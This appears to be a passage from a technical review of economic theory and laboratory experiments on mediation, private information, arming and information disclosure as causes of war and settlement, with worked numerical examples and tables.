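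| | Weak sides that admit weakness, half strong | Weak sides that admit weakness, a third strong | Disputes settled, half strong | Disputes settled, a third strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, best mediator | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Computer mediator | 57% | 64% | 55% | 46% |
| Student mediator | 38% | 49% | 50% | 40% |
| Direct talks | 31% | 30% | 57% | 49% |

Weak sides were about twice as likely to admit weakness to the computer as to their opponent, as the theory predicts. Strong sides mostly told the truth under every procedure. But the computer settled no more disputes than direct talks did, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. Student mediators had a significantly lower settlement rate, by about eight percentage points. All three procedures settled fewer disputes when strong sides were rarer, which the theory also predicts.

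The student mediators' results fit Hörner and colleagues' view that a mediator needs to commit herself to walking away. When half of all sides were strong and both claimed strength, the students quit 36% of the time and the computer 50%. Weak sides had less to fear from lying with the students, and they lied more. But the computer followed an announced programme and the students did not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of weak commitment from that of not knowing what the mediator would do.

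### Where the extra wars came from

Suppose half of all sides are strong. When one side claims strength and the other admits weakness, the computer proposes a 70–30 split in five cases out of eight and an even split in the other three. When both claim strength, it proposes an even split half the time and otherwise quits. If everyone were honest and accepted every proposal, war would occur only when the computer quit, in 12.5% of disputes.

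The computer classified 38% of weak sides as strong, either because they claimed to be strong or because they stayed silent and it assigned their strength based on the odds. As a result, it quit in about 20% of disputes. Strong sides that had told the truth also refused more than a third of the even splits they were offered.

Putting the average rates of lying and refusal back into the game gives a rough estimate of how much each contributed to war. If everyone had been honest but had refused proposals as often as they did, about 70% of disputes would have ended in peace. If they had lied as often as they did but accepted every proposal, about 80% would have. With both lying and refusal, 55% did.

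### Why any lie makes refusal worthwhile

As in the running example, the optimal programme leaves a strong side indifferent between accepting an even split and fighting. If both sides are honest about their strength, a strong side offered that split faces a weak opponent with probability 3/7, so its expected payoff from war is 50, the same as from the split.

If one weak side in ten claims to be strong, the computer mistakes some mixed pairs for strong ones and proposes even splits to them more often, so an even split becomes a slightly stronger sign that the opponent is weak. War is then worth 50.3 to a strong side, slightly more than an even split, so it does better to refuse. Other strong sides have the same reason to refuse. If they do, an even split can take effect only when the opponent is weak, which gives a strong side even more reason to refuse. Casella and colleagues prove that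 once any side of either type is expected to lie, however rarely, strong sides that have told the truth should refuse every even split. If they all do, peace falls from 87.5% to about 56%, even if almost everyone is honest.

This fragility arises whenever hiding the opponent's strength helps the mediator, because the programme with the least war then always leaves strong sides only just willing to accept.

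Even complete honesty does not ensure the peaceful outcome. If strong sides expect each other to refuse even splits, refusing is their best reply, and mutual refusal is also an equilibrium of the same programme. The programme has many other equilibria, including some in which every weak side claims to be strong and only one dispute in eight ends in peace.

Students who played strong sides and had told the truth accepted 64% of even splits. In theory, with so much lying, they should have accepted none. If they had all refused, the rate of peace would have fallen to about 38%. Only 5 of the 72 students in these sessions always followed the strategy of the most peaceful equilibrium.

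Caution about the gamble of war does not seem to explain why so many accepted. Casella and colleagues checked this against the practice rounds, where a weak side could play safe by demanding only 30. Students who did so more often were less likely to accept even splits later, the opposite of what caution would produce. A simpler explanation is that mistakes reduced payoffs only slightly. Given how the others played, 93% of the students lost less than 5% of their best possible payoff through their choices as a strong side, and 64% lost less than 5% as a weak side. Weak sides would have lost much more by playing at random.

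### Lies that cost the liar nothing

When only a third of sides are strong, the optimal programme hides nothing from a strong side. It proposes a 70–30 split to three quarters of mixed pairs, lets the rest fight, and always stops mediating when both sides claim to be strong. A few lies do not make refusing a proposal worthwhile, so in theory there should be no sudden collapse. In the laboratory, however, only 46% of disputes ended in peace, compared with a possible 78%.

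Part of the reason is that strong sides often hid their strength and then refused whatever they were offered. A strong side loses nothing by doing this, because it gets 70 from a weak opponent and 35 from a strong one whether they settle or fight. But hiding strength this way causes wars where there would have been settlements, and a weak opponent then loses the 30 it would have received. Casella and colleagues suggest that some students may have preferred to decide for themselves when to fight.

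They propose giving the programme some slack, so that honesty and acceptance are each strictly the best choice, but they did not test this. Their paper also describes a programme that hides no information, for the case where half of all sides are strong. It always gives a strong side 70 against a weak one, and lets strong pairs fight 80% of the time. In theory it settles 80% of disputes, and strong sides should keep accepting even splits until three quarters of weak sides lie. That robustness may not help much, however. With as many lies as the students told, the programme would leave so many pairs to fight that only about 54% of disputes would end in peace, even if honest strong sides accepted every even split.

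A cruder proposal might have done better when strong sides were rare. If a mediator ignores what the sides tell her and always proposes 70 for the same side and 30 for the other, the first accepts, and the second accepts unless it is strong. With a third of sides strong, this settles two thirds of disputes in theory. If a fifth of weak sides refused the 30, as they did with the computer, it would still settle 53%, more than any procedure in the experiment.

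### More peace than the theory allows

According to the theorem, 87.5% is the largest share of disputes that any procedure can settle between sides that reason perfectly and care only about their own payoffs, and some equilibrium settles that many. An experiment that finds less peace is consistent with the theorem, but it shows that people did not find the best equilibrium, which matters to anyone who wants to use the procedure. If an experiment finds more peace than 87.5%, people do not reason as the theorem assumes.

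*The Compromise Game* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2008) reports an experiment with 56 Princeton students. In every round, each student privately drew a strength between 0 and 100 and chose to fight or compromise. If either fought, the stronger side got 95 and the weaker got 5. If both compromised, each got 50 in some sessions and 40 in others. Because fighting destroys nothing and strength can take any value in a range, this is the limiting case in which, according to Bester and Wärneryd, no procedure can prevent war.

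Suppose that everyone with a strength below 60 is willing to compromise for 50. A side with a strength of 40 would beat two thirds of those opponents, so it should fight. So should anyone above 30, who would beat more than half of them. If only those below 30 compromise, then by the same reasoning anyone above 15 should fight. Repeating the argument leads to everyone fighting.

The students chose to fight only 50–70% of the time, and in some sessions nearly a quarter of pairs compromised. They fought less when the compromise paid more. Almost all of them followed a consistent rule, fighting above some strength and compromising below it. The typical cut-off was around 40, but the best reply to the others' choices was between 15 and 26. They showed little sign of learning over 40 rounds. Carrillo and Palfrey's best-fitting model assumes that players make random mistakes and fail to see what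 an opponent's willingness to compromise reveals about its strength.

The same failure could undermine a mediator who conceals information, because her proposals work only if the sides draw the right conclusions from them. Casella and colleagues know of only one other laboratory test of a mediation mechanism, by Blume, Lai and Lim. In their experiment, only one side had a secret and the sides could not go to war. Mediation made that side more honest and raised payoffs moderately, though by less than the theory predicts.

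Neither the mediation game nor the compromise game tests the theory's most useful prediction, that a fixed split prevents war when the prize is large enough to satisfy the strongest type on each side. *Contracting under Asymmetric Information and Externalities* comes closest, with an experiment on contracts. One player can carry out a project that affects another, and privately knows whether it would do so without a deal. In theory, the two can always reach an efficient agreement if the effect on the other player is large, but not always if it is small. The results broadly followed this pattern, but players often missed the efficient agreement even when the effect was large. So two sides may still sometimes fight when, in theory, a settlement could prevent war.

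*Contingent Reasoning and Conflict Resolution* (Baranski and Cox, 2024) looks more directly at what strong sides will accept. Each side is offered 60 for peace, while war pays 100 to the side with the higher secret number and nothing to the other. In one version either side can start the war, and in the other both must choose it, an assumption on which Fey and Ramsay disagreed with Slantchev and Tarar. Fully rational players should always fight in the first version and never in the second. Players who ignore what the opponent's choice reveals should fight in both whenever their number is at least 60.

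In Baranski and Cox's follow-up, *Bargaining and Conflict with Private Information and Communication* (2025), the sides can divide 120 tokens in steps of 10, either by an ultimatum or by marking every division they would accept. Baranski and Cox predict that no one will offer or accept a division unless it gives one side at least 100, which is what the strongest type expects from war. They registered the prediction in advance and scheduled the sessions to run until August 2026.

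### Private information against shifting power

All these experiments take private strength as the cause of war and test what a procedure can do about it. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2015, in print 2017) instead compared private information with Fearon's other main explanation, the inability to commit, using laboratory games designed to isolate the effect of each on the risk of conflict. The commitment problem sharply increased how often conflict occurred. When power was about to shift between the two sides, however, adding private information made no significant difference.

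Quek then examined Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War to see whether the commitment problem has a similar effect outside the laboratory. One case cannot show how often this problem causes war, but it counters the objection that we can learn nothing about governments from students playing for a few dollars.

The result on private information applies to disputes in which a coming shift in power already gives one side a reason to fight. If that reason is strong enough, private information may add little to the risk of war. Quek's experiments do not contradict the mechanism-design results, which hold the balance of power fixed. But they suggest that a fixed split that offers enough for the strongest type on each side to accept could still fail if one side expects to be much weaker later.

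## 2019: when refusing an offer changes how the enemy fights

Fearon, Bester and Wärneryd, and Fey and Ramsay all treat war as a lottery whose odds depend only on how strong the two sides are. Balzer and Schneider (2019) point out in *Belief Management and Optimal Arbitration* that such models assume that what a side learns in failed talks doesn't affect how it then fights. In these models, a general who learned that the enemy was weak would commit as many troops as one who learned that it was strong.

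*Necessary and sufficient conditions for peace* (Zheng, 2019) replaces the lottery with a model in which each side decides how hard to fight after seeing whether the other refused a settlement. A refusal may change what the opponent believes about the side that refused, and so how hard the opponent fights. A side therefore has to guess what the opponent would infer from its refusal before it can work out what war is worth to it.

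### A war in which the loser also pays

Zheng models war as an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins. The bids are military effort, and the winner takes the whole prize. The same effort is less of a burden for a stronger side. A side of strength t loses b/t, measured as a share of the prize, by exerting effort b. At an effort of 1.5, a side of strength 3 loses half the value of the prize, while a side of strength 1 loses more than the prize is worth. War causes no other losses in the model.

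A mediator proposes a fixed split. Each side accepts or refuses without knowing the other's answer. Both answers then become public, and the sides fight if either refused. Zheng can consider only fixed splits without losing generality, because in any procedure that never ends in war, a side must expect the same payoff whatever its strength.

Sjöberg's *Settlement under the threat of conflict* (2014) was a forerunner of this idea. In its model, extra effort improves a side's odds without guaranteeing a win, and the only secret is how much one side values what is in dispute. Greater uncertainty about that value makes the uninformed side expect less from a contest and the informed side expect more, so it has no clear effect on whether they can settle. Sjöberg had in mind disputes like the one over drilling near Norway's Lofoten islands, where official estimates put the oil at 105 billion kroner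 and the fishing industry at 25 billion. If the oil companies see themselves as favourites, a study that raised the estimated value of the fishery would make a deal easier, because both sides would expect a harder contest.

### What the opponent concludes from a refusal

If every type is expected to accept the split, a refusal has zero probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, gives no answer for such an event, so the opponent could conclude anything about the side that refused. The refuser learns nothing from the opponent's acceptance, because every type of opponent would have accepted.

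Take two sides that each have a strength of 1 or 3 with equal odds. Side 1 refuses an even split, and side 2 concludes that side 1 has strength 3. If side 2's effort were predictable, side 1 would spend slightly more and win, so both have to vary their effort at random. Side 1 will do this only if all the efforts it might choose are worth the same to it. An extra 0.3 of effort costs a side of strength 3 a tenth of the prize, so it must raise side 1's chance of winning by exactly ten percentage points. The rest follows by working down from the highest effort:

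- Side 2 is strong with probability 0.5, so the strong type's efforts cover a range of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. To keep that type indifferent in turn, side 1 must put 1.5/3 = 0.5 of its own probability on the same range.
- Side 1 puts its other 0.5 on the efforts that the weak type of side 2 uses. Effort costs that type three times as much, so these cover a range of only 0.5.
- Over that lower range, side 2 can place only 0.5/3, or 0.167, of its probability. The weak type has 0.5 to place, so it spends nothing in the remaining 0.333.

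Side 2 therefore gives up without a fight a third of the time and never spends more than 2. A strong side 1 can win for certain by spending 2, which costs it two thirds of the prize, so its war payoff is 0.333.

If side 2 instead concludes that side 1 is weak, it sees no need to exert an effort above 1, because a side of strength 1 would never exert more than that for a prize worth 1. If side 1 is in fact strong, it exerts an effort of 1 and wins for certain, using up only a third of the prize's value.

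| What side 2 concludes from the refusal | Side 2 gives up at once | Side 2's highest effort | War payoff of a strong refuser | War payoff of a weak refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side 1 is strong | 33% | 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Nothing | 0% | 2 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Side 1 is weak | 0% | 1 | 0.667 | 0 |

In Fearon's negotiations, every type wants the opponent to overestimate its strength. Once fighting starts, only the weak type still wants this, because a frightened opponent may give up. The strong type wants the opponent to underestimate it and fight less hard.

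Zheng proves this for the strongest type in general. That type can always win by matching the opponent's highest effort, so its war payoff is 1 minus the cost of doing so. The opponent's highest effort is greatest when it believes the refuser is the strongest type and least when it believes the refuser is the weakest. This needs proof because an opponent facing a strong enemy also gives up more often, so Zheng has to follow how each side's costs affect the other's behaviour. Ding (2026), in *An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions*, gets the result more directly by writing down the equilibrium for any distribution of strength. If one side becomes stronger at every rank from its weakest type to its strongest, its effort rises at every rank too, and so does the highest effort, which is always the same for both sides.

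### Implementable and secure peace

Since a side's war payoff now depends on what it expects to follow a refusal, "guaranteeing peace" can mean two things. Zheng calls peace implementable if, for some split, both sides always accept given some shared expectation of what would follow a refusal. Peace is secure if, for some split, every type accepts no matter what it expects to follow a refusal. The lottery models had no such distinction because a refusal did not change the odds.

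The strongest type is still the one to satisfy under either standard, since it expects at least as much from war as any other type of its side. For implementable peace, the most helpful expectation is that the opponent would take any refuser for the strongest type. The strongest type's war payoff is then equal to the chance that the opponent gives up at once. Call this chance c. When the two sides are alike, it solves

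z ∫ ds / t(s) = 1, with s running from c to 1,

where z is the greatest possible strength and t(s) is the strength of a side that ranks above a fraction s of all possible opponents. The equation repeats the steps of the example. As the opponent's rank falls by a small amount ds, its effort falls by z ds, and the refuser must put z ds/t(s) of its own probability on that stretch. The refuser's probability is used up when the rank reaches c, and opponents ranked below c spend nothing. A split has to give each side at least c, so peace is implementable if and only if c is at most one half. When the sides differ, each has its own c and the two must add up to no more than 1.

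For peace to be secure, the split must satisfy the strongest type even when it expects its opponent to take it for the weakest. Let a be the weakest possible strength and z the strongest. An opponent who thinks it faces the weakest type never spends more than a, so the strongest type can win by spending a, at a cost of a/z. It therefore needs 1 − a/z. Two identical sides need 2(1 − a/z) in total, which is no more than the prize exactly when the weakest type is at least half as strong as the strongest. Nothing else about the distribution of strengths affects whether peace between them is secure.

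| Possible strengths of each side | Strongest type's war payoff if the opponent takes it for the strongest | Strongest type's war payoff if the opponent takes it for the weakest | Implementable? | Secure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3, weak with probability 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.667 | Yes | No |
| 1 or 3, weak with probability 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.667 | No | No |
| 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0.368 | 1 | Yes | No |
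| 2 to 3, all equally likely | 0.150 | 0.333 | Yes | Yes |

With two types, c is the probability of being weak multiplied by 1 − a/z. For strengths of 1 and 3, peace is therefore implementable as long as no more than three quarters of sides are weak. When all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely, t(s) is s, the equation becomes ln(1/c) = 1, and c is 0.368. Zheng shows that c stays below one half for any evenly spread range of strengths, so peace is always implementable in those cases. Peace stops being implementable when weakness is common enough. If a side's strength is the square of a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, c is exactly 0.5 and an even split just holds. If it is the cube, c is 0.577 and no split works.

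As in Bester and Wärneryd's model, peace is easier to implement when strong sides are likelier. But if each side's weakest type is less than half as strong as its strongest, peace cannot be secure, however likely strength is. Even a very rare weak type can make peace insecure. For example, peace is secure when strengths run from 2 to 3, but not if there is also a one-in-a-million chance that a side has a strength of only 1, because a strong side can then hope that its opponent will mistake it for that weak type. In the lottery models, by contrast, a rare strong type made peace harder to achieve.

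In Zheng's most extreme example, one side's strength lies between 0 and a tiny number, and every type of the other side is stronger than that. Peace is implementable if the strong side gets everything, because the weak side expects nothing from a war against an opponent that takes it seriously. But peace is not secure, because the weak side may think that refusing would lead the opponent to assume the weak side's strength is zero and barely fight, so that a small effort would win the whole prize. The weak side would then reject any split that gave it less than everything.

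### Peace when refusing costs almost nothing

In the lottery models, peace required war to be destructive enough. In Zheng's model, peace can be implementable even though almost every type expects almost no losses from fighting.

Suppose all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely, and a side of strength 0.5 refuses an even split. It expects the opponent to take it for a side of strength 1. The opponent would then give up at once 36.8% of the time, and otherwise choose its effort so that each extra 0.1 of effort by the refuser raises the refuser's chance of winning by ten percentage points. For a refuser of strength 1, the burden of that extra effort equals a tenth of the prize, which exactly offsets the gain. For a refuser of strength 0.5, it equals a fifth. The weaker refuser therefore does best by making almost no effort and winning only when the opponent gives up. This gives it an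 expected payoff of 0.368 of the prize, so it prefers the even split. The same holds for every other type below strength 1. A side of strength 1 is indifferent among all efforts up to the opponent's highest, but it also expects 0.368 and so prefers the even split too.

Zheng concludes that assuming a fixed amount of destruction overstates how much destructiveness matters in explaining why peace is possible. This is right about the effort the refuser expects to spend, but the war would still be wasteful. In this example the opponent, expecting a much stronger enemy, would spend effort worth about 26% of the prize on average. It would win the other 63.2% of the time, so after subtracting that effort it too would end up with 36.8% of the prize. Refusing is unattractive because the opponent would be willing to waste that much, and outdoing it would take a great deal of effort.

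### The best procedure when some talks must fail

If peace is not implementable, some disputes will end in a fight whatever the third party does, and how the sides fight after talks fail depends on what they learned during the talks. Balzer and Schneider (2021), in *Managing a conflict*, look for the procedure that settles the most disputes in this case. They write about lawsuits, where the sides fight by gathering evidence, the side with better evidence wins, and each side privately knows whether evidence is easy or hard for it to produce.

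Strengths are again 1 and 3, and 80% of sides are weak. A strong side that refuses to take part expects 0.533 from a fight, so two strong sides together want 1.067 and no split of the prize satisfies both. The third party asks each side in private whether it is strong, then either divides the prize or lets them fight.

The third party could choose a failure rate for each pair of types, as in Bester and Wärneryd's least-war procedure. Balzer and Schneider instead describe the procedure by what each side believes about its opponent after talks fail. If strong pairs fail more often than others, for instance, each side will think its opponent is probably strong and will fight accordingly. These beliefs determine the failure rates up to a common factor, which the third party sets just high enough for strong sides to be willing to take part. Balzer and Schneider can therefore find the best procedure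 by searching over beliefs.

In the best procedure, the two sides begin as equals, but failed talks leave one looking stronger than the other. With these numbers, each side has a 20% chance of being strong before the talks. If the talks fail, both sides know that the chance is 60% for one of them, the favourite, and 40% for the other.

| Pair | Share of all disputes | Talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 4% | 54.5% |
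| Favourite strong, other side weak | 16% | 20.5% |
| Favourite weak, other side strong | 16% | 9.1% |
| Both weak | 64% | 3.4% |
| All pairs | 100% | 9.1% |

The lopsidedness reduces the effort spent on fighting. A weak side that probably faces a strong opponent does not try very hard, so its opponent can win without much effort. Because strong sides then lose less when talks fail, the third party can persuade them to take part while letting fewer talks end in a fight. But the side that would be the underdog in a fight has to get better settlements, which limits how lopsided the procedure can be. In *Unequal Peace*, Kamranzadeh and Zheng (2025) find that unequal treatment also helps a mediator who can make only one proposal.

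If the talks fail, what a side learns about its opponent does not depend on what it told the third party. Whether it is strong or weak, the favourite puts the chance of a strong opponent at 40%, and the other side puts it at 60%. If what a side learned did depend on its report, it could lie in the talks to learn more about its opponent and use this in the fight, while the opponent, unaware of the lie, fought as if both sides had been honest.

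No pair is certain to settle, not even two weak sides. Suppose the third party guaranteed settlement to weak pairs. When talks failed, a weak side would know that its opponent had claimed to be strong. It would be discouraged and produce little evidence, so a weak opponent that had bluffed could beat it without producing much itself. If two honest weak sides sometimes fight, a failure is a less clear sign that the opponent claimed to be strong.

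Every strong side expects 0.533, the same as if it refused to take part, and every weak side expects 0.461, compared with nothing if it refused. The favourite does better in fights, but the other side does better in settlements by enough to cancel this out. If unequal treatment still seems unfair, the third party can toss a coin in public, after hearing the reports, to decide which side will be the favourite.

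The talks also save effort when they fail. By Balzer and Schneider's formulas, the two sides together spend about 55% of the prize on a fight after failed talks, compared with 79% without talks. This fits a report from a federal court district in California, where 88% of participants said the benefits of trying to settle out of court outweighed the costs, although only about 60% of cases settled. But participants could have liked the process for many reasons, and the survey does not show that failed talks made their trials cheaper.

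Almost all of these results are the opposite of what Hörner and colleagues found for wars with fixed odds. In their model, the best procedure treats equal sides equally, lets weak pairs settle every time, and leaves a side's beliefs dependent on its own report. Balzer and Schneider confirm this with their own method, which suggests that the difference comes from how the fight works, not from the method used to find the best procedure. In both models, a mediator who hears each side separately and can commit to letting some talks fail does as well as an arbitrator.

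In Balzer and Schneider's version, the mediator sometimes offers one side nothing, with odds that depend on what both sides report about their strength. That side refuses and the case goes to court. Neither side can check that the mediator follows the announced odds, so both have to trust her. Balzer and Schneider therefore give an alternative in which she guarantees a settlement when both sides claim to be weak and draws lots in public when both claim to be strong. Some weak sides then claim to be strong, so two weak sides still sometimes fight.

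### What a mediator can expect the sides to believe

Zheng's implementable peace applies when a mediator can coordinate what the two sides expect after a refusal, and secure peace when she cannot. If the mediator always succeeds, nobody ever refuses, so she can't check whether the sides would follow her guidance about refusals, and the sides can't learn from experience that their hopes about refusing are mistaken. Some talks do fail in Balzer and Schneider's procedure, so experience there can correct mistaken hopes, but only about the fights that follow failed talks. Nobody refuses to take part, so the value of staying out remains a guess. Balzer and Schneider assume that the opponent would infer nothing from a refusal, but a strong side that instead hoped to be underestimated would expect 0.667 from staying out, more than the 0.533 it gets by joining.

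In the example with equal odds of strength 1 and 3, a weak side that refused an even split and was then taken for weak would get nothing. Only a strong side could gain by refusing and being underestimated, so an opponent who thought this through would conclude that the refuser was strong. Secure peace therefore protects against a hope that the refusal itself tends to undermine. The expectation behind implementable peace is more reasonable. Zheng reports that his condition still holds under two standard tests in game theory that restrict which types an opponent may suspect after a surprising move.

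But leaders do not always think things through, and sometimes the opponent is complacent before the talks begin, as Russia was towards Japan in 1904. A strong side facing such an opponent does not need to guess what its refusal would make the opponent believe.

A less demanding test is to assume that the opponent infers nothing from a refusal and fights as it would have without any talks. In a war between identical sides, the highest effort then equals the average strength, so the strongest type's war payoff is 1 minus the ratio of the average strength to the greatest. An even split therefore prevents war if the average strength is at least half the greatest. With two types, this is Zheng's condition for implementable peace, so the mediator does not need to persuade anyone to fear a refuser. With strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1, an even split only just meets the condition. When strength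 is the square of an evenly drawn number, the average is a third of the maximum and the strongest type expects 0.667 from refusing. Peace is still implementable, but only if each side believes that a refusal would alarm the other.

Mediators sometimes try to shape such beliefs. Robert Gates used war games to show India and Pakistan what each could expect if it chose to fight. But he could not control what either would infer from the other's refusal, and without that control a mediator can be sure of peace only when even the weakest plausible opponent is a serious one. *Peace through bribing* (2021), which models the same kind of war, finds that when one side makes the offer itself, a take-it-or-leave-it bribe can never make peace secure.

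## 2019 to 2026: arming before the talks, revealing strength, and shifts in power afterwards

The models so far take the number of strong sides as given. Bester and Wärneryd show that peace is easier to guarantee when more sides are strong, but they do not ask whether anyone would pay to become strong. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) adds that choice to Hörner, Morelli and Squintani's mediation model. Each side starts weak and can secretly pay a cost k to become strong. The two sides then negotiate, and if they fail to agree, they fight with the usual odds.

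### Why secret arms rule out certain peace

In a procedure that never ends in war, all types of a side must expect the same payoff. Arms then bring no gain, so nobody buys them. But if nobody has arms, a side that secretly arms can refuse to settle and beat its weak opponent 80% of the time. In the running example at θ = 0.8, that war is worth 0.64, or 0.14 more than an even split. So if arms cost less than 0.14, under any procedure some sides will arm and some disputes will end in war.

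The peace condition is stricter when sides can arm secretly and cheaply. If half the sides are strong for reasons outside the model, an even split can guarantee peace for any θ up to 0.769. With secret, cheap arming, a side that is the only one armed must expect no more than half the prize from war, so θ cannot exceed 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Secret arms cannot deter an attack, though arms that both sides could see might.

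### Talks that encourage arming

Suppose θ is 0.8 and arms cost 0.09. Without talks, both sides demand a share of the prize at the same time. They split anything left over equally, and they fight if the demands exceed the prize. In the equilibrium that is best for the two sides, a strong side demands 0.64 and a weak side demands 0.36, so they fight only when both are strong.

If half of all sides arm, a strong side expects 0.52 (the average of 0.64 against the weak and 0.4 against the strong), and a weak side expects 0.43 (the average of 0.5 and 0.36). The 0.09 difference equals the cost of arms, so no side gains by changing its decision. A quarter of disputes end in war.

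If the sides can first talk and announce their strength, some pairs that both claim to be strong agree on an even split. For any given number of strong sides, this makes war less common. But it also makes arming more attractive, because strong sides avoid some of the losses from war while weak sides gain nothing.

The advantage of being strong is 0.14 − 0.1f, where f is the chance that a strong side goes to war. A strong side that never fought would get 0.14 more than a weak one against either type of opponent, and each war with another strong side leaves it 0.1 worse off than an even split. The advantage equals the cost of arms only when f is one half. If talks help strong pairs to settle, more sides arm until f is one half again.

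If talks let one in eleven pairs of strong sides settle, 55% of sides arm. A strong side still fights half the time because it meets strong opponents more often, so the overall chance of war is 0.55 × 0.5, or 27.5%.

| At θ = 0.8, with arms costing 0.09 | Sides that arm | Disputes that end in war | Each side's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 0.430 |
| Open talks that settle one strong pair in eleven | 55% | 27.5% | 0.423 |
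| Confidential mediator | 44% | 16.7% | 0.443 |

Meirowitz and colleagues prove that this happens with any open talks that make peace more likely for a given level of arms. The proof requires the cost of arms to be within a certain range, which is 0.082 to 0.099 in this example. It also compares situations in which no side wants to change its decision about arming, and the most effective talks may not lead to such a situation. Here they would make arming worth at least 0.099 as long as fewer than 58% of sides were armed, so more sides would arm. At 58%, an even split would keep the peace and arms would be worth nothing, so the theorem does not cover those talks.

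### Why a mediator discourages arms

A confidential mediator also lets some strong pairs settle, but the strong still expect exactly what they would get from war, as they do without talks. The weak do better because, when they face a strong opponent, she sometimes hides their weakness and proposes an even split. Arming therefore gains a side less, so fewer sides arm.

The mediator discourages arming even though the sides have decided whether to arm before she arrives and she only wants to settle their dispute. To get honest answers, she has to make claiming strength as unattractive as possible to a weak side, and this also makes becoming strong unattractive. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that a third party who set out to limit both arming and war could do no better without money or information of its own.

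The mediator's advantage depends on strong sides accepting even splits that are worth no more to them than war, and the students in Casella and colleagues' experiment often refused such splits. The mediator must also be able to walk away, although the result still holds if there is a small chance that she cannot.

Other kinds of outside help might also encourage the disputes they are meant to settle. Meirowitz and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alan Kuperman presenting evidence that the prospect of humanitarian intervention has emboldened weaker groups to provoke stronger ones. *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, by Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, examines how intervention affects the incentive to arm.

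### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

So far, a side could only claim to be strong. If it could prove its strength, for example by admitting inspectors, a weak side could no longer pose as strong, so a peaceful procedure could give the two types different shares. In the running example, equals could split the prize evenly and a strong side could get 80% of it against a weak one. A strong side would expect 0.65 of the prize and a weak side 0.35, whereas war would give them 0.65θ and 0.35θ. Both types would prefer the settlement whenever war destroys anything, so the peace condition would no longer matter.

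Strong sides usually have a reason to offer proof of their strength, and once they do, a side that offers none reveals that it is weak. But proof can be dangerous, as it would have been for Japan in 1904. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a dispute of this kind, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar.

Suppose side 1 makes the only offer and war costs each side 0.1. Side 2 would win 60% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, and side 1 thinks the two are equally likely. Side 1 could offer 0.5, which both types would accept, leaving itself 0.5. But it does better by offering 0.2, which only the weak type accepts, because its expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. So the two sides fight whenever side 2 is strong.

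A strong side 2 could admit inspectors and get an offer of 0.5, but the inspectors would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. Side 1 would not attack a site at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one, but it would attack if it knew the right site. If the attack reduced side 2's payoff by 0.1, admitting inspectors would leave side 2 with 0.4, less than the 0.5 it expects from war. Side 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and war happens even though it could have proved its strength.

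DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this problem by making disclosure conditional. Each side chooses a commitment device, such as a contract or a computer program, that fixes in advance what it will do and what it will reveal. Both can depend on the device the other side has chosen. For example, side 2 could commit to admitting inspectors only if side 1's device rules out an attack on the weak point and gives 0.55 to a strong side 2 and 0.25 to a weak one. If side 1 chose any other device, side 2 would reveal nothing and refuse to settle. If side 1 chooses such a device, the strong type gets 0.55 instead of the 0.5 it would get under the ultimatum, the weak type gets 0.25 instead of 0.2, and side 1 expects 0.6 instead of 0.55.

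The theorem covers any number of sides and any game with private information. If the sides have such devices, every feasible outcome is an equilibrium as long as it gives each type at least what that type could secure if the others tried to punish it without revealing their private information. These equilibria include efficient outcomes, in which no one could do better without someone else doing worse, so private information no longer makes war unavoidable. But war can also be an equilibrium, and the devices do not ensure that the sides will choose a peaceful one.

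The assumptions are strong:

- Nobody can fake a disclosure.
- Each device binds its owner and can respond to the other's device.
- The sides share a trustworthy source of random numbers.
- They have agreed which of the many possible outcomes to aim for, because the devices in the theorem cooperate only with the exact devices they expect.

DiGiovanni and Clifton relax the last assumption for computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program simulates the other and cooperates if the other would. To keep the simulations from going on forever, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. If that probability is 1%, a side can gain at most about 2% of the largest possible payoff by using a different program.

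Shared code might give away private information, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the programs could inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on a secret. They describe their result as an ideal, since neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time were transparent enough to achieve it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) point out in an earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, that side 2 would not need a conditional device if it could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. Inspectors who reported only whether the army was strong would be enough.

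Settlements based on proven strength would also reward arming. If a strong side got 80% against a weak one and equally strong sides split the prize evenly, arms would be worth 0.3 of the prize against any opponent. Arms cost 0.09, so every side would arm. There would be no wars, but each side would end up with 0.41, less than the 0.43 it expects without talks. Terms that favoured the strong less would encourage arming less. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would increase arming or reduce it.

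### Learning what victory is worth

Bester and Wärneryd found that better information about an opponent's strength can widen the scope for peace. Sorokin and Winter instead study what happens when each side learns more about how much it would gain by winning, but nothing about how much its opponent would gain.

In their model, two sides escalate a confrontation until one concedes or a disaster that neither controls occurs. There is no prize to divide. The side that concedes gets 1, the other gets 1 plus its benefit from prevailing, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. The probability of peace is the probability that one side concedes before a disaster.

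Suppose each side knows only that its average benefit is b. By holding out a little longer, it risks losing the safe payoff of 1 but gains b if the opponent concedes. The risk and the gain balance when the opponent concedes at 1/b times the rate at which disaster strikes. The two sides together concede at 2/b times that rate, so the probability of peace is 2/(2 + b).

| Possible benefits, all equally likely | Peace if each side knows only the average | Peace if each side knows its own benefit |
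|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| 0 to 2 | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| 0 to 10 | 28.6% | 53.3% |

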